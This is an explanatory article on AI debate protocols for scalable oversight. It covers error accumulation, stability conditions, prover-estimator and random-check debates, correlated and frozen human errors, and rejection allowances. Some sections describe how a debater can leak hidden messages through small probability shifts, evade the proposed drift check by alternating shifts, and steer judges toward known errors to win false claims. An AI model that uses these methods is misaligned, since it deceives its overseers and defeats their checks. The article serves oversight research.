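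If Alice is honest but her prediction is half a point off on one question in a thousand, Bob can abort at that question and will almost certainly win, provided he knows the raters better than she does. If both debaters have the same wrong model of the raters, Bob sees no reason to abort, so nobody asks the raters, who could correct the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the theorem still holds when the debaters' model of the judge is only approximately correct.

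Since the protocol treats the frequency of people's answers as the truth, it reproduces any misconception they share. The topics for future work in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' conference slides include questions that judges systematically get wrong.

Random error also counts as part of the truth unless M corrects for it. Suppose a study is flawed and each rater has a 20% chance of missing the flaw. If M asks one rater, it will keep the study 20% of the time, and the debate will reproduce this. If M instead takes the majority vote of fifteen raters, it will keep the study only 0.4% of the time. Whoever writes M therefore decides whether to report a 70–30 split as the answer, by asking once, or to treat the minority as mistaken, by taking a majority.

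### Hidden messages within the tolerance

Because Alice's probabilities only have to be approximately right, she has some freedom in choosing them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Rayne Holland, Liming Zhu and Jason Xue, CSIRO, September 2026) shows that she can use this freedom to send information unrelated to the verdict. In the paper's example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, but Alice also wants to convey that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody has asked about. She can win the debate honestly while choosing evidence that hints at this second claim.

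In the mathematical version, the hidden claim Q is either +1 or −1. At each step Alice computes an honest estimate and then shifts it by a small amount Δ, up if Q is +1 and down if Q is −1. Each shift is too small for Bob to challenge successfully. But over a long transcript, the entries contain slightly too many ones or slightly too few, and a reader who knows what to look for can infer Q.

Holland and colleagues measure the leak as the mutual information between Q and everything the verifier sees, given the original question. This is the number of bits by which the transcript reduces uncertainty about Q. If Q is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the measure ranges from 0, when the transcript reveals nothing about Q, to 1, when it reveals Q completely. It includes all the available information, whether or not anyone notices it.

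They prove that shifts below 1/(16d) have almost no effect on who wins. If M says yes with probability 0.9, Alice wins between about 89% and 91% of debates against an honest Bob. The leak, however, grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until little uncertainty about Q remains. (At one point the paper's discussion gives the growth as ΔT, but the theorem and its proof have Δ²T.) The surplus of ones grows in proportion to ΔT, while the random scatter grows as √T. When the ratio of surplus to scatter is small, information is proportional to the square of that ratio, and therefore to Δ²T.

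We can roughly estimate how long a transcript this takes. For K = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400. Suppose each step would otherwise be a 50/50 chance, and a reader guesses Q by checking whether more than half the entries are ones.

| Steps that involve chance | Chance of guessing Q correctly |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 53% |
| 100,000 | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 80% |
| 5,760,000 | 98% |

The attack is therefore slow, and steps with only one possible result don't contribute to it. The attack also depends on who reads the transcript. Holland and colleagues assume that the verifier sees the whole transcript when Bob doesn't abort, but in the protocol of Theorem 6.2 the verifier doesn't have time to read that much and needs only the last entry. The leak is a bigger concern when developers keep whole transcripts for auditing or reuse them, which the paper also discusses.

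An abort can reveal Q much faster, because it puts the disputed probability on the record. An honest estimate from R samples is always a multiple of 1/R. Adding or subtracting Δ usually produces a number that isn't, and the remainder shows which was done, so a reader who knows R and Δ can recover Q from the last decimal places of one figure. Holland and colleagues mention changing the precision of the reports as a possible countermeasure but don't analyse it. Rounding would remove the information in the decimals, but Alice would still have a choice wherever a question has several correct answers. In another of their examples, a program searches a list for any marked entry. Every entry it returns is correct, but it can signal Q through its choice of entry by looking slightly more often in one half of the list.

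Their main countermeasure lets Bob make a second kind of challenge, that Alice's probabilities have drifted in one direction over the last W steps. The verifier then samples human answers for each of those steps and rules against Alice if the average deviation is at least 1/(4d√W). Because random errors partly cancel over a long window, this check can detect steady shifts as small as 1/(d√W). An honest Alice still wins at least 3/5 of the time when the claim is true, while an Alice who uses a shift that large wins at most 1 time in 150.

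To catch a shift of 1/2,400 with K = 1, the check needs a window of 256 steps. The verifier takes 192d² ln(100W) samples for each step, so one challenge requires about 11 billion human answers if people answer all of them. A shift just too small to catch can still leak information, and the amount grows with T/(d²W). Keeping the leak small in longer debates therefore means increasing W in proportion to T. The number of human answers then grows with the length of the argument, and the protocol loses the advantage it was designed to have.

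Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied, and a simple variation gets around it. Alice and her intended reader could agree in advance to reverse the direction of the shift at every other step. The deviations would cancel within any window of even length, and the reader could still recover Q.

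## How small errors in judgement add up across an argument

Each small error in an honest Alice's estimates is harmless on its own, but a long argument can contain thousands. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) warn that in a procedure of T steps, changes of only about 1/T in the judge's answer probabilities can add up to a large change in the conclusion.

Suppose a legal contract is acceptable only if all 100 of its clauses are, and every rater would approve every clause. The procedure M checks each clause in turn and always returns yes. If the approval rate for each clause drops to 99%, a change nobody would notice on a single clause, M returns yes only 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If M checked only whether most of the clauses were acceptable, the same drop would make no visible difference.

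### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant K measures how fragile a procedure is in this sense. Compare the real judge H with any other judge H′ whose probability of saying yes differs from H's by at most δ on every question. M is *K-Lipschitz* at H if swapping H for H′ changes M's own probability of saying yes by less than K times δ, whatever the input:

|P(M says yes with H) − P(M says yes with H′)| < K × δ

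K never has to be much larger than T. If we swap the judges one step at a time, each swap changes one answer's probability by at most δ, so it changes M's probability of yes by at most δ, and T swaps change it by at most Tδ. The contract example shows that K can be that large. If raters approve each of T clauses with probability p, M outputs yes with probability pᵀ, which falls T times as fast as p when p is near 1.

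A vote is less fragile. Suppose M puts T different questions to the judge and follows the majority of the answers. If raters split evenly on every question, K is about √(2T/π), or 8 for 99 questions. If three-quarters of raters would say yes to every question, K is only about 3, because the probabilities have to fall a long way before the outcome is in doubt. So K depends on the judge as well as on the procedure. (These values for votes are simple calculations, not figures from the paper.)

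K also determines whether the protocol saves any human work. Theorem 6.2 requires human answers in proportion to K², against at most T without a debate, so the debate can need fewer answers on long arguments only if K grows more slowly than √T. The contract is far from meeting this condition, since K² is 10,000 for an argument with 100 questions, even before multiplying by the theorem's very large constant. The evenly split vote is right on the boundary, because K² grows in proportion to T, at about 0.64T. With a three-to-one split on every question, K stays below about 4 however many questions there are, so the debate does save work if the vote is long enough.

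### Prover-estimator debate

In the 2023 protocols that use cross-examination, Alice has to write out the whole argument. A recursive debate, in which she splits a claim into sub-claims and the debaters pursue only one of them, would be much shorter. But it is vulnerable to *obfuscated arguments*, a problem that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

Suppose N is the product of two large primes, and Alice says that N is prime. She splits the numbers from 2 to √N into 100 intervals and claims that each one contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that N isn't prime, so Bob knows there is a false claim. To find it he would have to factor N, which nobody knows how to do quickly. If the rules make him name the false claim, he will probably name the wrong one and lose.

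Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 and revised it in July 2026. It has a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob, who can state his uncertainty instead of locating the mistake.

1. Alice answers the main question with yes or no, and Bob states how likely he thinks a yes is. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's figure matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest figure is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims. An agreed rule turns answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim.
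3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's distribution and applies the rule. Alice wins or loses the difference between the result (1 for yes, 0 for no) and Bob's earlier figure. On average she gains only if Bob's old and new estimates are inconsistent in the direction she named.
5. Alice chooses a sub-claim, and the process repeats with Bob's probability for that sub-claim as his latest figure.
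6. After d rounds of splitting, the judge answers the question that remains, and this answer replaces the random draw.

In the example with N, Bob can say that exactly one of the 100 claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives every claim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever interval Alice picks, its claim is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only one percentage point and Alice earns almost nothing.

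A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. Suppose her argument has 100 true sub-claims and needs all of them. Bob again says that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. He can then consistently give the main claim a probability of 0% and each sub-claim 99%. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but Alice can't show that he is off by more than one percentage point on any sub-claim.

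The protocol therefore works only for arguments that small errors can't overturn. A split is *ρ-stable* (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if, whenever each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. This must hold for every ε, however the errors are related. An argument that needs all of its 100 sub-claims has ρ = 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a review in which two-thirds of studies find that a drug works and the majority decides, which has ρ = 4.

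If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her splits are ρ-stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. This is possible because the rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so when Bob finally has to abandon a lie, or the judge contradicts it, Alice gains more than she lost in all the earlier rounds. If Alice gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that holds her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. So she does best by answering correctly.

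This second guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge's payoff may not identify the right answer to a particular one. It also assumes that Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob then finds his best reply to it, an arrangement known as a Stackelberg game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly whenever both players' strategies are near-optimal, where ε is a small error parameter.

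Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If Alice is honest but can find only unstable arguments, she loses, even when both debaters know she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this outcome because the protocol can't separate true unstable arguments from false ones.

Bob's strategy could be very hard to find. The proof builds it with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice, and training would have to find the strategy some other way. The bound on the strategy's size contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is about 134 million for nine sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. Bob also needs roughly the same knowledge as Alice. Irving, replying to a comment on the protocol, said the result wouldn't hold if Alice were a much stronger model than Bob.

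The 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one sub-claim is true given the answers to others. The revised definition uses the overall probability of each sub-claim.

### Checking a sub-claim at random

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Its guarantee is also stronger, because it holds for each question and not just on average.

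One of their examples is a social-science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. People agree to accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If most don't, then at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of picking one she is wrong about.

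If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false one can change the majority, and checking one of the 50 at random finds it only 2% of the time. Li and colleagues let Bob reject an argument this fragile without checking any papers.

*Fractional block sensitivity* extends this reasoning to any rule for combining answers. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block B add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

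ρ = minimum of Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ over the members of B ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B

Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66 papers, so a weight of 1/17 on each paper is enough, and ρ = 66/17 ≈ 3.9. (The papers by Li and Brown-Cohen and their colleagues round this to 4.) This is the same ρ as in the definition of stability. The table shows how quickly ρ rises as the vote gets closer.

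| Papers that Alice says support the claim, out of 99 | False papers needed to change the majority | ρ | Minimum chance that one check finds a false paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 | 4% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

If a claim needs all n of its sub-claims, each one is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ = n. But ρ depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule. If she says the claim fails because one particular sub-claim is false, reversing that answer is the only way to change the conclusion, so Bob checks that sub-claim and ρ = 1.

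Everyone agrees on the combining rule and a limit for ρ before the debate starts. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits the current claim into q sub-claims and answers each of them. If the rule applied to her answers doesn't give the answer she has already claimed, she loses.
3. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of the split. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
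4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights tᵢ, and Alice has to defend her answer to it by splitting it in the same way.
5. After d levels, the judge answers the question that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches.

Alice always wins if she is honest, can find splits below the limit, and can answer every sub-claim. If her main answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), where ρ is now the limit. The proof follows a false answer down the levels. When Alice's answer to a claim is false, her wrong sub-answers form a sensitive block, since correcting them would change the conclusion. That block has weight at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a false sub-answer with probability at least 1/ρ. He has to do this d times in a row, which gives the bound of ρ^(−d).

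With ρ = 4 and d = 3, he succeeds on average at least once every 64 runs. After 293 runs, he has a 99% chance of having caught a false answer. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, an exhaustive check would cover 99³ = 970,299 final questions.

Bob needs to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion, but not which of them are false. In the example with N, he could reject Alice's argument as too sensitive without factoring anything, because it needs all 100 intervals. An honest Alice who claimed that some other number was prime would need a better argument than a list of intervals. Because Bob's method doesn't depend on Alice's strategy, each debater does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob has to tailor his reply to Alice.

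They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as an oracle. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the questions at the bottom are different. Anyone who wants to be right with probability 1 − ε must then learn the answers to at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d of those questions. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and a 1% error rate, that is 63 questions. A checker who asks fewer will usually miss some sensitive block, and reversing the answers in that block would change the conclusion without the checker noticing.

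This bound applies to Bob and the judge together, so it includes the answers that Bob predicts for himself. It therefore doesn't conflict with the 2023 protocol for a fixed judge, in which people answer at most one question but Bob checks the whole argument himself. A protocol could get around the bound only by using some fact about how people judge, beyond the answers they give.

### When the final answer may be wrong

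Li and colleagues justify the limit on sensitivity on the grounds that human judgement is fuzzy. If people judge each paper loosely, nobody should trust a conclusion that one wrong paper would overturn. Yet the judge in their proofs is deterministic. The limit on sensitivity controls how well Alice can hide a false sub-answer, but it does not protect the judge's last answer, which decides the run.

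It is simple to add noise to that answer. (The calculations in this part follow from the rules of the protocol and are not published results.) Suppose again that the judge errs with probability η, independently each time. An honest Alice always arrives with a true answer, so she loses with probability η. A dishonest Alice arrives with a false answer at least ρ^(−d) of the time, so her chance of losing can be as low as

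η + (1 − 2η)/ρ^d

For ρ = 4, d = 3 and η = 0.05, this is 0.05 + 0.9/64, or 6.4%, while an honest Alice loses 5% of runs. With a perfect judge, a single loss in 293 runs would show that Alice had given a false answer somewhere, but with this judge, even an honest Alice has only about a three in ten million chance of getting through all 293 runs without a loss.

Developers could run many more debates and compare Alice's loss rate with 5%. They would need about 5,900 debates, each with one human answer, to tell a 5% loss rate from a 6.4% loss rate with a 1% chance of error in either direction.

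Repeating the final question takes fewer human answers. If nine people answer it in every run and the majority decides, the verdict is wrong about 0.003% of the time. An honest Alice then has a 99% chance of getting through all 293 runs, which use 2,637 human answers. The number of answers falls further if one person answers first and seven more answer only when that person contradicts Alice. Alice loses a run only if most of the seven contradict her too. This takes 308 runs and, when Alice is honest, about 420 human answers on average.

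| Levels (d) | Loss rate of a dishonest Alice (an honest one loses 5%) | Human answers if whole debates are repeated | Human answers if only adverse answers are rechecked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27.5% | about 50 | about 20 |
| 2 | 10.6% | about 470 | about 95 |
| 3 | 6.4% | about 5,900 | about 420 |
| 4 | 5.4% | about 86,000 | about 1,800 |

In deep debates, each extra level multiplies the work of repeating whole debates by nearly ρ², or 16 in this example, because the gap between how often honest and dishonest debaters lose shrinks while the noise stays the same. Rechecking reduces the noise, so the work grows by a factor of only a little more than ρ per level. The final verdict's error rate needs to be well below ρ^(−d), which is 1.6% for d = 3. One ordinary rater won't achieve that, but several independent raters can if most people get the question right.

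### Spot checks without a second debater

Chen and colleagues also rely on stability, but use it to remove Bob altogether. They call a computation *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output, for any input. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so under this definition, changing an answer also means recalculating the questions that follow from it.

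In their simplest protocol for such computations, a single AI system first uses a cryptographic fingerprint to commit to the full list of questions and answers, so it can't change the list afterwards. It then gives a short proof that the computation, run with those answers, ends in yes. The verifier picks about 1/ε entries at random and asks the oracle whether their answers are right. If the claim is false, more than a fraction ε of the entries must be wrong, so the checks will probably find one. With ε = 0.05, 90 checks find a wrong entry at least 99% of the time, whether the list has a thousand entries or a million.

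The guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power, since one with unlimited power could break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions without this restriction, but these require more interaction. All their versions need an explicit description of the whole computation at the start, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice make up the splits as the debate goes on.

Noise causes the same problem here as in debate. If raters err 5% of the time, an honest system passes 90 checks in a row only about 1% of the time. Having five more people recheck each adverse answer keeps error rates at 1% or less in both directions, and takes about 120 human answers in total on average (again by simple arithmetic).

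Robustness is essential to this approach. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol with a single prover can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. As an alternative to robustness, they propose an oracle whose answers must come from a low-degree polynomial, so that a single query is enough. They suggest that a database could be put in this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement has this structure.

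### Which arguments are stable enough

All three conditions exclude arguments that a few wrong answers can overturn, but they allow for different patterns of error. The table applies them to 99 questions, assuming that the judge is fixed and that errors then change its answers.

| Condition | Errors it allows for | 66 of 99 answers are yes, majority decides | All 99 answers must be yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
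| K-Lipschitz | a small chance of error in each answer, independent of the others | K ≈ 2.8 | K = 99 |
| ρ-stable | a small chance of error in each answer, related in any way | ρ ≈ 3.9 | ρ = 99 |
| ε-robust | any set of wrong answers, up to a fixed share | 16 wrong answers are harmless | one wrong answer is fatal |

Suppose each of the 66 yes answers has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the other 33 answers are right. It would take at least 17 errors to change the majority. The chance of that is about one in 50 million if the errors are independent, but 19% if they are correlated in the worst possible way. Papers that share a faulty dataset could produce correlated errors like these, which ρ-stability accounts for and the Lipschitz condition does not.

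Robustness applies equally to all the answers, so spot checks under this condition are spread evenly over the 99 papers, and each has a 17/99, or 17%, chance of finding a false one. Bob's chance is higher, at 26%, because he checks only the 66 papers that Alice counts in her favour. Robustness also has to hold for every input, so a majority rule fails if some inputs produce close votes, even when the current vote is lopsided.

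Arguments that need every step to be correct fail under all of these conditions, and splitting them more finely doesn't help. For example, the midpoint method repeatedly halves a T-step computation, and both halves must be correct, so ρ is only 2 at each level. But there are d = log₂ T levels, so ρ^d = T, the same as checking every step.

Asking several people each question reduces random error, but a small share of wrong answers can still change the result. If 15 people vote on each clause of the 100-clause contract, eight wrong answers about one clause are enough, and they make up only about 0.5% of the 1,500 answers.

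These methods therefore work well for conclusions supported by much more evidence than they need, but badly for proofs and contracts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest. For software, they suggest that Alice supply many tests, so that her case doesn't depend on any one of them.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, report a more general method for the original version of the protocol. If the basic claims in an argument have enough independent evidence behind them, Alice can build a stable version of the argument by repeated majority voting, a technique John von Neumann devised for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. But someone has to establish that the evidence is independent, and they ask whether a human judge could do this even for three pieces.

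Barnes doubts that the protocol removes the problem she described. In a comment on their post, she points out that the protocol rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, and that making an argument more stable tends to make it longer. Her own experiments with human debaters had problems with obfuscation and instability. She thinks the honest debaters could plausibly have avoided some of these problems by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

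Jacob Pfau, another commenter, proposes a test of how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge doesn't, and they debate whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

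## Errors that asking again does not remove

The fixes described so far either ask more people a question or spread an argument over more evidence. Both depend on people's mistakes being independent, and modelling the judge as a random function doesn't guarantee that.

### Raters who share mistakes

Suppose m raters answer a question drawn at random from a large set, and each scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let σ² be the variance of one rater's score and r the correlation between any two raters' scores. The variance of the sum has m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

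σ²[(1 − r)/m + r]

The first part shrinks as m grows, but the second part stays at r, so the variance never falls below rσ². The table uses raters who are right 80% of the time, so σ² = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

| Raters | Standard deviation if r = 0 | Standard deviation if r = 0.1 | Equivalent number of independent raters if r = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 points | 40 points | 1 |
| 15 | 10.3 points | 16.0 points | 6.3 |
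| 100 | 4.0 points | 13.2 points | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 12.7 points | 9.9 |
| no limit | 0 | 12.6 points | 10 |

With a correlation of 0.1, even a million raters are worth no more than ten independent ones. In general the ceiling is 1/r.

Shared misconceptions produce this kind of correlation. Raters may answer each question independently, but if most of them are wrong on some questions and right on others, one rater's mistake makes it more likely that the next rater is wrong too. One everyday cause, according to *Query K-means Clustering and the Double Dixie Cup Problem* (2018), is that non-experts often take their answers from the same source, such as the first Google result.

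The correlation alone doesn't determine how often a majority is wrong. Suppose that on one question in ten, every rater copies the same web page, which is right 80% of the time. Even an enormous panel will be wrong on 2% of questions. Now suppose there is such a page for every question, but each rater has only a 32% chance of copying it. The correlation is again 0.1. A panel of 15 is wrong about 7% of the time, but a panel of 1,001 is wrong only about 0.05% of the time. Larger panels help as long as most raters answer correctly, and here 54% do even when the page is wrong.

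Majority voting can work without full independence. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026), which minimises a function by comparing pairs of points, requires only that each reply has a better than even chance of being right, whatever the earlier replies were. Raters who all copy the same page don't meet this condition, because after several wrong replies the next will probably be wrong too. The result also doesn't cover noise that approaches a coin flip as the function's values at the two points get closer, and people's judgements of close calls may be noisy in this way.

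Listening to a debate doesn't always correct a mistaken belief either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries, in which about half the judges started with a correct general belief and the rest with an incorrect one. As the title states, people corrected their judgements through debate, but weaker AI models did not.

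### Fresh noise and frozen noise

Computer scientists also study oracles with *frozen* noise, which give the same answer each time a question is repeated. *Fresh* noise changes each time someone asks. *Clustering with Noisy Queries* (2017) assumes frozen noise for an algorithm that sorts items into groups by asking whether two items belong together. Each answer has a fixed chance, below one half, of being wrong. One reason to assume the noise is frozen is that each answer may already combine several workers' replies. *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (2021) uses the same model and a harsher one, in which the oracle can give the most damaging answer whenever two values are close.

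A clustering algorithm can get around frozen noise by asking different questions. To decide whether item A belongs with item B, it can compare A with 15 other members of B's group and take the majority answer. This works if the errors fall in random places and nobody steers the algorithm towards them. The second condition fails in a debate, because a debater steers the judge towards errors.

Suppose a debate can end in any of 10,000 leaf questions. With fresh noise, the judge has a 1% chance of error each time a question is asked, while with frozen noise, the judge always gets the same 9,900 questions right and the same 100 wrong. Testing the judge once on each question in a random sample would give an error rate of about 1% in both cases. But when the noise is frozen, a dishonest Alice who knows the judge's errors can steer the debate toward one of them. If she can hide her lie in any of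 k places, the chance that at least one is a question the judge gets wrong is roughly 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

| Places where Alice can hide the lie | Chance that she wins, fresh noise | Chance that she wins, frozen noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |

(These figures, like the other calculations in this part, are simple arithmetic and not published results.)

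Alice can discover the errors during training. If she tries leaf questions at random, she has a 95% chance of hitting a frozen error within 300 debates, and after that she can win with the same question every time. With fresh noise, winning once with a question doesn't help her win with it again.

Frozen noise also hurts an honest Alice. With fresh noise and a 1% error rate, she wins 99% of debates, even about a 400-step argument. If the noise is frozen, the judge has a 98% chance of getting at least one of the 400 steps wrong, and if Bob knows which one, he can name it and win. Alice could protect herself by predicting the judge's answers and writing those down instead of the true ones, but her transcript would then contain the judge's mistakes, and its conclusion might be false.

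Making a judge deterministic can turn harmless noise into errors that debaters can exploit. Suppose people answer each of 10,000 questions with a 20% chance of error, and developers store one answer per question. About 2,000 of the stored answers will be permanently wrong. Storing the majority of 15 answers to each question reduces this to about 42, but it requires 150,000 human answers, and debaters can still look for the remaining errors.

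Fixing the random seed of an AI judge has the same effect. It also lets a debater who can predict the judge try different wordings of a question until one produces an error. Developers could stop debaters from searching for errors that depend on the seed by choosing it after the debaters' final statements. They could then record the seed so that the verdict can be reproduced. Errors that the model makes under every seed would remain.

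### Assuming that only a few answers are wrong

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a way to handle errors that repeat. It models the judge as H: X → ΔY and starts from the usual claim that M(H) is safe, meaning that a long procedure M would give a safe answer if humans answered all of its questions. For this to hold, M must repeat questions often enough to overcome random noise and find different questions wherever people are systematically wrong.

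Irving considers this a lot to ask of M. He starts instead with a procedure N that would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. Developers could then change the debate protocol or build a more robust M from N. Either way, they need an assumption about how often people are wrong. Irving proposes claim G, that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. Claim G doesn't require anyone to know which questions those are. The post doesn't define "wrong" for a judge whose answers vary, but a natural reading is that the judge's most likely answer is wrong, since asking repeatedly can correct other errors.

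In the proposed protocol, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. The protocol gives Bob a new power, called *Bob rejection*. He chooses a classifier R that marks each possible question as accepted or rejected, and R may reject at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ. If the debate reaches a rejected question, Bob can replace the human answer with any other answer.

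Bob's allowance helps when a claim is false but human mistakes make it look true. If claim G holds, all of those mistakes fit within the allowance, so Bob can reject exactly the questions humans got wrong and restore the right answers. But a dishonest Bob can use the same allowance to replace right answers with wrong ones. Irving concludes that when both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that still holds despite errors on a fraction ε of the questions.

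In the review where 66 of 99 papers support a claim and the majority decides, suppose μ gives each paper equal weight. If ε is 15%, Bob can reject 14 of the supporting papers, which leaves 52, so Alice still wins. If ε is 20%, he can reject 19, which leaves 47, and she loses. Any mistakes people actually make add to Bob's rewriting, so a true claim may need an argument that can survive errors on 2ε of the questions.

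The result is less clear for debaters with limited computing power, because they can use only rejection rules that they can describe efficiently. Irving suspects that something meaningful still holds, but he isn't confident.

### Which questions count

The size of ε means little until someone specifies a distribution of questions μ, and Irving says that his protocol is misleading without one. μ could be either a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the judge.

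People's error rates on the natural and induced distributions can be very different. In the example with 10,000 questions, people get 100 wrong, so their error rate is 1% on a natural distribution that weights all questions equally. If the debaters learn to steer every debate to one of those 100 questions, the error rate on the induced distribution is 100%. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't make the debate safe.

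Developers may not know the natural distribution, but they can always find the induced one by watching the trained debaters. However, the induced distribution changes as the debaters learn, so an error rate measured early in training may be out of date by the end. Claim G remains an assumption about people with either distribution.

Even with a known μ, Bob can't simply write down his classifier. For questions of 100 bits, a full list would have about 10³⁰ entries. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, in its place:

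1. The debate starts with a question.
2. The protocol saves a snapshot of Bob at that point. This is Cliff, who can say whether to reject any given question. He returns to the saved state after each reply, so he can't adapt his answers to earlier ones.
3. The verifier draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

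Both debaters continue from a point after the snapshot, so they know what Cliff will do. The check in step 3 needs no human answers. Distinguishing a 1% rejection rate from a 2% rate takes about 3,100 sampled questions, with a 1% chance of error in either direction.

Cliff has the difficult task of working out, before he knows where the debate will go, which questions people would get wrong. Building Cliff gradually during the debate might help, but Irving doesn't know how to do it. The same question can come up in different branches of an argument, so there is no simple way to divide the allowance among them.

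### How large is ε?

Wei Dai raised two objections in a comment on the post. He first asked how anyone could measure ε, since many of the questions people would judge have no independent source of right answers.

Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example by giving a team of experts more time, and can compare these with ordinary answers. If a team checked 300 answers drawn from μ and found no mistakes, developers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. This check works only if they know μ, which Irving acknowledges is hard, and it misses mistakes that the experts share.

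The other option is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its intended task, and then reduce it slightly. Irving says that this "isn't amazing" but expects developers to set many safety parameters that way. It gives the largest allowance that still lets the system make progress, which may be smaller than the actual human error rate.

Dai's second objection is an analogy in which the human judge is replaced by a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about whether one particular program stops, and μ weights all programs equally. Only a tiny fraction of programs are relevant to that one, so Bob can reject every relevant query and stay within his allowance. Alice then has little chance unless she can prove the answer without the oracle.

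The same thing can happen in the review of 99 papers. If μ covers 10,000 questions on many subjects, an ε of 1% lets Bob reject 100 of them, which is enough to cover the whole review. A large majority then doesn't protect Alice. Dai asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the main question. In the version with Cliff, Bob does, because the snapshot comes after the question. Irving replied only about how to set ε, and he has not answered the analogy in the comments.

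Making Bob commit to his classifier before he sees the main question might fix this, though neither of them discusses it. The commitment would stop a dishonest Bob from aiming his whole allowance at one topic. An honest Bob could still mark all of people's mistakes in advance, because their mistakes on a given leaf question don't depend on which debate it belongs to. But he would need to know people's mistakes on every subject, which would make Cliff's task even harder.

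Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, thinks the model of human error is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and the error rate depends on the person and the task. Some of these causes produce mostly random errors, but manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. In the post's notation, H depends only on the question x, so the model can't represent a judge who becomes less accurate over a long afternoon unless x also includes the circumstances.

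### What a safety case needs from people

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. In the version UK AISI published as a post, M is a computation that produces every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges assess each line of argument. Debate is supposed to give the same result with a fraction of the computation, so the case requires M to produce true answers on most tasks, even after small disturbances.

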